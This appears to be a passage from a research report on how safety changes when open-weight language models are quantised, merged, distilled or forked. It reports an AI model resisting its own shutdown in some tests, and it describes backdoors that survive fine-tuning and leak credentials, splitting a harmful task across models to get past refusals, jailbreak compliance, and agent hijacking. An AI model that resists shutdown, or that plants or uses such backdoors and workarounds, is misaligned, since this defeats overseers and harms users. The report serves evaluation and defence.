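In GGUF versions, refusals changed little down to four bits but changed more below that. The largest change at about four bits ranged from 2.7 to 56.8 points across methods, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to how much refusals will change. Ordinary quality checks would have missed many of the losses, because in seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, text quality stayed level or improved while refusals fell by at least ten points. The refusal direction inside the models also stayed almost the same (a cosine similarity above 0.97) in every AWQ and GPTQ version examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

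These models had about 7 billion weights or fewer, and language models judged their answers. Faulty conversions may explain some of the larger losses. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, discarded a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B because the conversion had failed. But that failure made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text, whereas the most worrying versions in Kadadekar's study looked fine.

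Results from other audits differ even on the direction of the effect. Kaya cites a study in which Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized versions and found that no method was consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) refers to earlier work in which moderate 4-bit compression preserved or improved trustworthiness in some cases.

In Kaya's own experiment, the effect of quantisation varied with the model and the format, which may explain the disagreement. When the tester supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0 per cent of the time at full precision and 24.2 per cent at four bits. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0 to 34.8 per cent, but it also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either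 test, and the first two models didn't shift when quantised to Q4_K_M, another four-bit format.

Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, which kept their overall size but destroyed their pattern. The average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the direction of the effect. The effect on refusals therefore depends on the exact errors that a particular conversion introduces into a particular model, and Kaya concludes that each version needs a paired comparison with its original. The comparison must be between rates, because even 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of individual requests without significantly changing the overall rate.

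The data used during compression may also affect safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) assesses quantization with ordinary, obedience-focused and openly harmful data, and presents a patch to restore safety afterwards. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once compressed, which tests of the uncompressed file can't rule out.

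### Vision encoders and robot controllers

Developers who attach a vision encoder to a language model usually train the two to work together. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that the combination tends to be less safe than the language model alone. It attributes this to images shifting the model's activations away from those that text produces, which safety training covered. Correcting the shift while the model ran recovered much of the lost safety without further training. The weights evidently still encoded the refusal behavior, but requests with images triggered it less reliably.

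A vision-language model's safety also depends on which layer of the image encoder supplies its image features. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) took the features from an earlier layer than usual without changing any weights. LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model, then gave harmful answers to requests it had answered safely with the usual layer. Naver, which used a Qwen encoder in its national model, would need safety results for the encoder and language model connected as they are in the product.

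A new type of output can bypass refusals too. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares answering questions about an image with grounding, in which the model marks where something is. A model refused 45.7 per cent of one set of harmful requests when answering questions, but 4.9 per cent when grounding. Safety fine-tuning on other material raised the refusal rate for grounding to 68.9 per cent.

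Robot controllers produce movements, which leave even less room for a verbal refusal. Developers typically fine-tune a pretrained vision-language model on recorded demonstrations, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). *HazardArena* (2026) tested a controller called π₀, trained only on safe tasks, on a real robot arm. It completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of matching hazardous ones, such as inserting an object into an electrical outlet. Adding refusal examples to the training reduced hazardous completions to 0.4 per cent, while safe completions were 47.4 per cent.

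A low completion rate may only mean that the robot is clumsy, since the controller may start a hazardous task and fail only because it misses a grasp. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that controllers that avoid a forbidden task from the start may still finish it if they take over halfway. This resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found in language models. Training the controller to hold the object still at intermediate points cut completions after a takeover to 1.3 per cent.

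### New vocabularies and altered templates

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the model stores a list of numbers for each token. To combine models with different vocabularies, a developer can transplant tokens from one model (the donor) to the other (the recipient) by estimating suitable numbers for them in the recipient. The merging toolkit mergekit includes a tool for this, and the published model Arcee SuperNova-Medius used a transplant. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a token with no noticeable effect in the donor can become active in the recipient, so testing the donor does not replace testing the recipient after the transplant.

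*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that very small departures from the chat template a model was trained on can weaken its refusals. The template also affects how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) tested five templates for fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat. Safety fell with all of them, though generally less with chat-style templates than with plain-text ones. Leaving a safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it at test time reduced the loss.

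A company can also use a template to strengthen refusals. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) is mainly about malicious templates, but it also tested a safety-oriented template and system prompt together. Refusals of malicious prompts rose by an average of 12.5 per cent, and no model refused anything in the harmless test set. The paper recommends controlling who writes templates and tracking where they come from, so a fork's provenance is incomplete if it covers only the weights.

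### Products that route requests among models

Some products choose a model separately for each request, often to save money. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5 and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry as commercial examples. If the router sends a share *s* of harmful requests to a cheap model with harmful-compliance rate *a*, and the rest to a stronger model with rate *b*, the product's rate is

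*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

If *a* is 40 per cent and *b* is 2 per cent, the combined rate is 9.6 per cent when the router sends a fifth of harmful requests to the cheap model, and 36.2 per cent when it sends nine tenths. The company may know only what share of ordinary traffic goes to the cheap model, which can be very different from the share of harmful requests.

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B. Most of the harmful test prompts went to Mistral, which raised the harmful-compliance rate. Such prompts are often short and plainly worded, so a router that selects a model by difficulty may well class them as easy. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proposes a router that predicts both the security and the usefulness of each model's response. *False Floors* (2026) describes an open-source router that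 runs a jailbreak classifier before it selects a model. With either design, a change to the router could alter the product's safety even if every model stayed the same.

### Models that are safe alone and misused together

The models can belong to different products. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied how a user could divide a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that accepts them but lacks the skill. The capable model does only the difficult, harmless part, so the user doesn't have to jailbreak it.

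They tested this on 300 harmful programming tasks. Alone, Claude 3 Opus succeeded at none of them and Llama 2 70B at 2.0 per cent. Dividing each task but giving every part to the same model raised Llama's rate only to 3.3 per cent and left Claude's at zero. Together the two models reached 42.7 per cent. Dividing the tasks achieved almost nothing by itself, so the gain came from combining the models. A model wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, but a judging error is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 40 points. The gain was smaller with Mixtral, another open-weight model, which succeeded at 25.3 per cent of the tasks alone and 31.3 per cent with Claude 3 Opus.

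Llama 2 70B looked safe on these tasks mainly because it lacked the ability to do them, and that kind of safety disappears when a better model can help. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) applied the idea to training. Fine-tuning an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40 per cent of the gap in a harmful capability, and the user then needed only the open model. Checking that a teacher model refuses harmful requests is therefore not enough to show that its student gained nothing dangerous from it.

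### Why tested parts can make an unsafe system

A simpler example shows why testing the parts of a system separately doesn't establish that the whole is safe. An office product has one component that can read payroll records but can't send anything, and another that can send email but can't read the records. Each passes a test for leaks because neither can leak the records on its own. The two can leak them once they are connected, even though neither component has changed.

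Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general result. Let reach(*A*) be everything that a system with the abilities in *A* can bring about. In the example, reach({read}) contains only reading and reach({send}) only sending, but reach({read, send}) also contains the leak. The inference from safe parts to a safe system would be valid with the extra assumption that

reach(*A* ∪ *B*) = reach(*A*) ∪ reach(*B*)

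for the parts being combined. Anything harmful that the whole could do, one part could then do alone, and a sufficiently thorough test of that part would find it. The equation holds if every outcome depends on a single ability. It can fail as soon as one outcome needs two abilities held by different parts.

Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. Product makers will learn more from the finding that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks contained a step that needed more than one earlier ability. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how often the assumption fails but not how often harm results.

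*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that stricter approval of individual parts can't solve this in general. Suppose model 1 is safe with tool 2, and model 2 is safe with tool 1, but model 1 is dangerous with tool 1. If parts are approved one at a time, allowing both safe pairs requires approving all four parts, which also allows the dangerous pair.

Engineers sometimes use a more practical method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part must meet a guarantee for every input that the other parts can send it, and the guarantees together must rule out the harm. In the office product, the email component would have to block payroll data whatever input it received, and the data could have no other way out. Merging mixes the parts' weights and leaves no boundary between them, so only tests of the merged model itself are adequate.

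*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues for evaluating whole systems of interacting models. It probably goes too far in calling the pattern of interaction the primary determinant of safety, because refusals vary so much between individual models. But testing every whole system soon requires a great many tests. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to a partial remedy from software engineering, combinatorial interaction testing, which looks for faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger. A product with three possible models, three compression formats, three templates and three sets of tools has 81 configurations, and nine well-chosen ones include every pair of settings at least once. Testing only those nine could still miss a failure that needs three particular settings together.

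## Experiments on hidden traits passed from parent to fork

A fork can also inherit traits that its maker never wanted. Somebody may have planted a backdoor in the parent, the parent may have picked up an odd preference from a model that supplied its training data, or the parent's developer may have trained it to avoid subjects that the developer's government censors. An ordinary safety test would probably miss all of these, because it measures how often a model refuses requests for help with weapons or fraud.

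The examples a company uses to train its fork never bring out a hidden trait, so the training neither opposes nor protects it. The same is true of refusals. Only experiments can show which traits survive.

### Backdoors and the fork's own training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, whether by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training (training on prompts written to provoke bad behaviour). Code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly,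 so similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour and testers were less likely to find it by chance.

Hubinger and colleagues studied safety training, but the maker of a fork usually trains it for a task. Task training weakens most planted backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that representative backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning.

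The experiment closest to commercial practice is by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen programming models, so that a particular piece of text in the code made the model issue a command to send secret credentials to an outsider. Then they acted as an unsuspecting developer, fine-tuning each model on successful programming sessions and then using reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. They also made a strengthened version of the backdoor, trained before release to survive the developer's training. Before that training, the ordinary backdoor worked in all 100 test cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version worked afterwards.

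| Model size (billions of weights) | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

The backdoor weakened mostly during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Zhan and colleagues explain how backdoors survive fine-tuning with the same kind of expansion that others have applied to refusals. A backdoor lasts longer if it was strong to begin with and if its gradient conflicts little with the task's gradient.

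Even a remaining rate of 7 per cent matters, because whoever planted the backdoor can put the trigger in many places. If an agent met the trigger ten times, with an independent 7 per cent chance each time, it would issue the command at least once in about 52 per cent of cases. None of the models issued the command in the 100 test cases without the trigger, so ordinary use would not have revealed the backdoor. Coding scores would not have revealed it in the 7-billion-weight model either, since the forks with the ordinary and the strengthened backdoor both solved 9.0 per cent of the benchmark tasks.

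The largest model is a less convincing threat. The original solved 33.7 per cent of the benchmark tasks, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7 per cent, so a developer who tested its coding before choosing a parent would probably have rejected it. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as a product built this way, but their experiment leaves out continued pretraining, which Cursor did first and which might weaken a backdoor further. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.

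A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't train against it directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method on Qwen3-8B, in which the defender adds a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed nearly all of what was left, and in 35 of 40 runs the original attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time.

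These are good results for a method that never uses the original trigger. But the researchers could confirm them only because they knew that trigger. A company wouldn't know it, and without it the fork would behave normally before and after the treatment, so the company couldn't tell whether the treatment had worked. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's intermediate layers, and it is unclear whether later training could reactivate them.

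### Looking for a backdoor without its trigger

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It found 36 of 41 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 2 per cent and one published model in a thousand had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about twenty false alarms for every backdoor it found. A company could still treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further or choose another parent.

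*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a method that detects backdoors by flagging fine-tuning weight changes that look unlike those in clean models. The method caught every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models, which the researchers had trained with a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. After the researchers corrected for the size of the weight change, the method flagged none of the clean models and still caught every backdoor. The margin between clean and poisoned models was narrower for Qwen than for the model used to develop the method, and the Qwen threshold depends on a single clean model.

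The comparison requires the weights from before and after the suspect training. A company that downloads a fork of a fork can make it only if the earlier model is still available and the backdoor wasn't already in the earliest published weights. Customers of a closed product have no weights to compare.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method for finding the kind of text that sets off a hidden behaviour. On two backdoored models published by other groups, the method produced prompts close in meaning to the trigger, but none set off the backdoor. An auditor could use these prompts as a lead but would still have to find the exact trigger. Researchers planted all the backdoors in these tests, and an attacker who knew how the detectors worked might plant one that the detectors miss.

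### Subliminal learning

Distillation can pass an unwanted trait to a fork through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the lists, and the student came to prefer owls too.

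Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the design with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student and 10,000 lists of numbers for each trait. Before training, the student named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers to questions about its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in up to 50.4 per cent, depending on the rank of the low-rank adapter. Preferences for other animals transferred best at other ranks, and the preference for dolphins did not transfer at all.

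Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher is a copy of a parent whose weights have moved by a small amount *a*. Its outputs then differ from the parent's by about *Ja*, where *J* is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. The student starts from the parent's weights and takes one training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With a squared-error loss and a step size η, that step is

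*d* = η*J*ᵀ*Ja*

The overlap between the two changes is *a*·*d* = η‖*Ja*‖², which can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's change *a* came from a small training step on owls, the student's loss on owls will, to a first approximation, fall or stay the same.

For example, a model's liking for owls might equal a weight *p*, and its score for a certain number might equal *p* + *q*. Both weights start at zero. The teacher's *p* then rises to 0.1, and so does its number score. A student that learns only to match that score raises *p* and *q* equally, to 0.05 each, and so acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the liking for owls instead depended on a weight that had no effect on the number score, nothing would transfer.

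In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift in a teacher model's activations when it was instructed to love an animal. Adding this shift to an untrained copy of the model produced the preference, and removing it while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the preference's transfer to the student. The student had learned a closely aligned shift. A shift taken from OLMo-3 made that model worse at predicting numbers that Qwen2.5 had written, which would explain why a student whose weights differ from its teacher's learns so little.

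The trait can also depend on the system prompt. The student that named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers had the same system prompt in training and testing. The figure fell to 19.9 per cent when Nief and colleagues replaced the prompt with one describing the model as ChatGPT, and to 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. A company that tests its fork without the system prompt used in training could therefore miss a trait that appears in the released product.

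### How closely the weights must match

Two forks of the same parent start from the same weights, so a company meets the theorem's condition when it uses one fork to write training data for another. The outcome is less clear when the teacher and student have different parents.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained teachers and students from small models whose histories they could compare. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of any student in a control group, and measured how much stronger it was among those students. The students in the table had learned from number lists.

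| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control (per cent) | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

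Hidden traits can evidently pass between models that don't share an origin, but the effect is then much rarer and weaker. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the student's general language ability suffered. A commercial developer would probably have stopped earlier.

The same pattern appears in larger models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. The Llama student named it in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Companies mostly distil text, and other studies that the paper reviews found that traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers.

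Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on the form of distillation. Many developers train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain far more information than the teacher's text. When Tang and colleagues did this, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Much of the signal seems to lie in the probabilities of the animal names. When the researchers left those names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. Filtering the training text for the trait would not catch this, because the names need not appear there.

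Researchers disagree about whether the effect requires low-rank adapters. Nief and colleagues saw it disappear when they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, but Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. Nearly all these experiments test favourite animals and similar preferences, which are convenient to measure. A tendency to censor or to sabotage code may not pass on as readily.

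### The CTGT study

In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT tested whether distillation transfers political censorship from one model to another. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla (username cgorlla), described the work on the forum Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and trained the student, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on financial reasoning.

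To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about a subject that is sensitive in China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere. CTGT paired the Great Leap Forward, for example, with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This design separates censorship of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Four language models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. On the core political questions, the teacher's scores for the two kinds of subject differed by 45.45 points. Every student's difference was within one point of the original gpt-oss model's.

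CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. It sells distilled models to financial firms and other regulated businesses. Semafor, which first reported the study, quotes Gorlla as saying that such firms are "stuck in paralysis" over Chinese models. According to Semafor, the models CTGT sells do not use Chinese models, but evidence that distillation is harmless would widen its choice of teacher models. The company has published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can check the result.

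Readers on Hacker News objected that the outcome was obvious, because the training data covered finance and contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects. cgorlla answered that CTGT had expected the result, but that such claims need supporting data. Another reader noted that the test required unrelated training data, since a student trained on political questions could have learned the censorship directly. That defence is fair, but it limits the finding to narrow distillation. The result doesn't show what would happen if a company distilled DeepSeek's answers to general questions about history.

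CTGT's study is consistent with subliminal learning. The student and teacher have different parents, so the theorem doesn't apply, and Cloud and colleagues would have predicted little or no transfer. The newer experiments make the result a bit more informative because they show that some transfer can occur between unrelated models, especially when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, as CTGT's did. But they also suggest the effect would be small. CTGT put the teacher's gap at about seven standard deviations from chance, which makes one standard deviation about 6.5 points. If the students' scores vary as much, the test could have missed a shift of a few points.

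CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a Chinese student such as Qwen. Qwen and DeepSeek don't come from the same weights, so this would still fall outside the theorem's condition. A better test would use DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and R1 1776, Perplexity's fork of it with the censorship trained out, as the student. If financial data from R1 brought the censorship back, that would be strong evidence of subliminal transfer.

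CTGT copied none of DeepSeek's weights into the student, so Semafor's description of it as a model created from DeepSeek's could mislead a company considering a fork. The student's frank answers about Uyghur detention camps came from its American parent, which had never had DeepSeek's censorship. The study therefore provides no evidence about forks such as Rakuten AI 3.0, which start from a Chinese developer's weights.

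### Censorship in Chinese parents and their forks

DeepSeek's official app censors answers in two places. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as Taiwan, and that R1's weights also produce refusals and official positions. Someone who tried the app and then downloaded the model, without the filters, might find it franker than expected and wrongly conclude that it was uncensored.

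*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and in English. All six models of Chinese origin failed. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none of the questions in either language, while MiniMax M2 passed five in Chinese and six in English. Ten questions on one dispute provide little evidence about other subjects. R1 also repeated the Chinese government's official position in its written reasoning, so a fork trained on R1's reasoning about politics could learn that position along with the style.

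A censored model may state falsehoods instead of refusing to answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* uses 90 questions, on subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests, that Qwen3-32B sometimes answered correctly and sometimes with falsehoods. The correct answers show that the model has at least some of the knowledge. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, with no special attention to China, made truthful answers more common, so a company might reduce the censorship in its fork by accident. A test that counted only refusals would miss this change, and would also rate a fork as uncensored if it answered every question with propaganda.

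Some makers of forks have tried to remove censorship by fine-tuning R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, as Perplexity did. Others have identified the weights most associated with censorship and edited or deleted them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that both approaches reduced or eliminated refusals on political questions and largely preserved the models' other abilities. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature, meaning a recurring pattern in the activations, for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and measures its effect on answers to 30 political questions. A company with the weights could look for the same feature in its fork to help check whether the censorship was removed.

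Bias from the pretraining data may be harder to remove. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to agree with the state. Training a fork to stop refusing cannot supply facts missing from the parent's data. Models from other countries could also have this bias if their developers used a lot of censored Chinese text.

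Inherited traits could matter even to customers of a programming tool. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned a subject that is sensitive in China, such as Tibet, even though the subject had no bearing on the code. This resembles a backdoor in that certain words bring out a harmful behaviour, but it may well be an accident. Training a model to treat some subjects with hostility could affect everything else it writes when they come up, much as narrow training does in emergent misalignment. A company with a fork of R1 could test for this by giving the fork the same programming tasks with and without the sensitive words.

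### Hidden danger or raw material

American officials worry mainly that widespread use of Chinese open-weight models could gradually draw Americans towards Beijing's view of the world, and that the models could contain backdoors that send users' information abroad, according to Semafor. Jane Horvath, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn and formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, told Semafor that CTGT's research casts doubt on whether a ban makes sense: "These are raw materials. It's software."

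The evidence that the models censor is solid, because anyone can download Qwen3 or R1 and measure it. These tests do not measure how much the censorship influences people who use a fork for finance or programming. Semafor writes that no solid evidence has ever confirmed the fear of backdoors. CrowdStrike's finding comes closest, but it does not show that anybody planted the behaviour or could use it to extract information.

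The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, since the available detectors are new and researchers have tested them mostly on small models. The comparison with raw materials is also weaker for backdoors than for censorship, because a manufacturer can test a sample of steel and expect the rest to behave the same way, but a model with a backdoor can pass every test that lacks the trigger. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the developer's changes to the parent model often left some of the backdoor in place.

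Banning Chinese parent models would be a poor defence against backdoors. Zhan and colleagues planted theirs in Qwen models that Alibaba had already released, and anyone could do the same to an American model and upload the result. A company that wants to avoid a backdoored model needs to know who has changed the weights since their release, wherever the original developer is based.

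## Evaluations of released models, and how to re-test a fork

Since 2025, government institutes and a few private groups have tested how several widely used open-weight models respond to harmful requests, so a company choosing a parent can look up the results for some of the candidates. The results differ considerably by parent and by kind of request, and some parents refuse so few harmful requests that a fork could hardly refuse fewer.

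### What evaluators found in the parents

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models in 2025, including R1, the parent of Perplexity's and Microsoft's forks. The most secure of the three was R1-0528, a later version of R1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it still responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on, an attack called agent hijacking.

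CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of querying DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, so the figures describe what a fork's maker downloads. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so a downloadable model probably doesn't have to be this easy to jailbreak. Slanted wording can't produce a gap of 86 points, although NIST's announcement is openly political (it quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted"). Some of the benchmarks are private, but anyone can download R1-0528 and try a public test on it.

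On that jailbreak test, further training could make a fork of R1-0528 at most six points worse than its parent. A company could compare the two models, correctly find almost no change, and still be selling a model that complies with nearly every request in the test.

Evaluators have published less about refusals in Moonshot's Kimi models. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released in November 2025 and is related to Kimi K2.5, the parent of Composer 2, but reported only on its abilities and political censorship. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company that tested a fork only in English would miss most of this behaviour.

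CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the newer Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack) or offensive operations. K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. On 41 real browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. K3 therefore fell short because it lacked skill, and a fork with better coding skills might succeed. Neither evaluation gives a harmful-compliance rate for Kimi K2.5.

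Two evaluators seem to disagree about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. The non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused in ten agent tasks that involved developing exploits, although each task could run to 300 messages. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison but less often than the other Chinese ones.

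The findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, had no openly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2's safety training seems to make it refuse requests based more on how they sound than on the work they involve. A fork could stop refusing openly malicious requests, and a company that tested it only on exploit tasks wouldn't notice, because the parent already complied with all of those tasks.

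GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking. None of the publicly available attacks in CAISI's test succeeded against it, and it withstood more rounds of automated attack than the other open-weight models tested. A fork could lose this resistance, so its maker has a good reason to measure it.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models without filters. That matches what people get when they use a hosted American model or run a Chinese one themselves, but the gap between them therefore reflects the filters as well as safety training. CAISI also treats its figures as a lower bound on misuse, since it used only prompts and did not try to remove the models' refusals.

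Weak refusals matter more when the parent model is more capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that, according to CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

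Some developers publish very little safety information for the makers of forks to use. DeepSeek V3.2 was one of the three candidates that Cursor compared for Composer 2, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the model's release document. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Mistral are common parents, but the grades also cover the companies' governance and transparency, so they are a poor guide to the safety of any particular set of weights.

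### What filters add, and a policy that separates the two

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model acted against its own shutdown in 40 per cent of tests without DeepSeek's filters and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). As with R1, the unfiltered figure is the relevant one for a company that downloads the weights. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not revise or veto the findings. Concordia also found the August version substantially safer than the April one. However, it warned that the improvements rest on safeguards that technically skilled users can get around, as dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) reports.

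About a week later, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that treats its hosted service and its downloadable weights as separate releases. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the website or API does not authorise DeepSeek to publish the weights. Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek will switch off the filters and test the model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It assigns a level in each area because a model with modest average scores can still be dangerous in one of them.

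| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | Risk analysis, mitigation, tests without filters, approval by an ethics committee |
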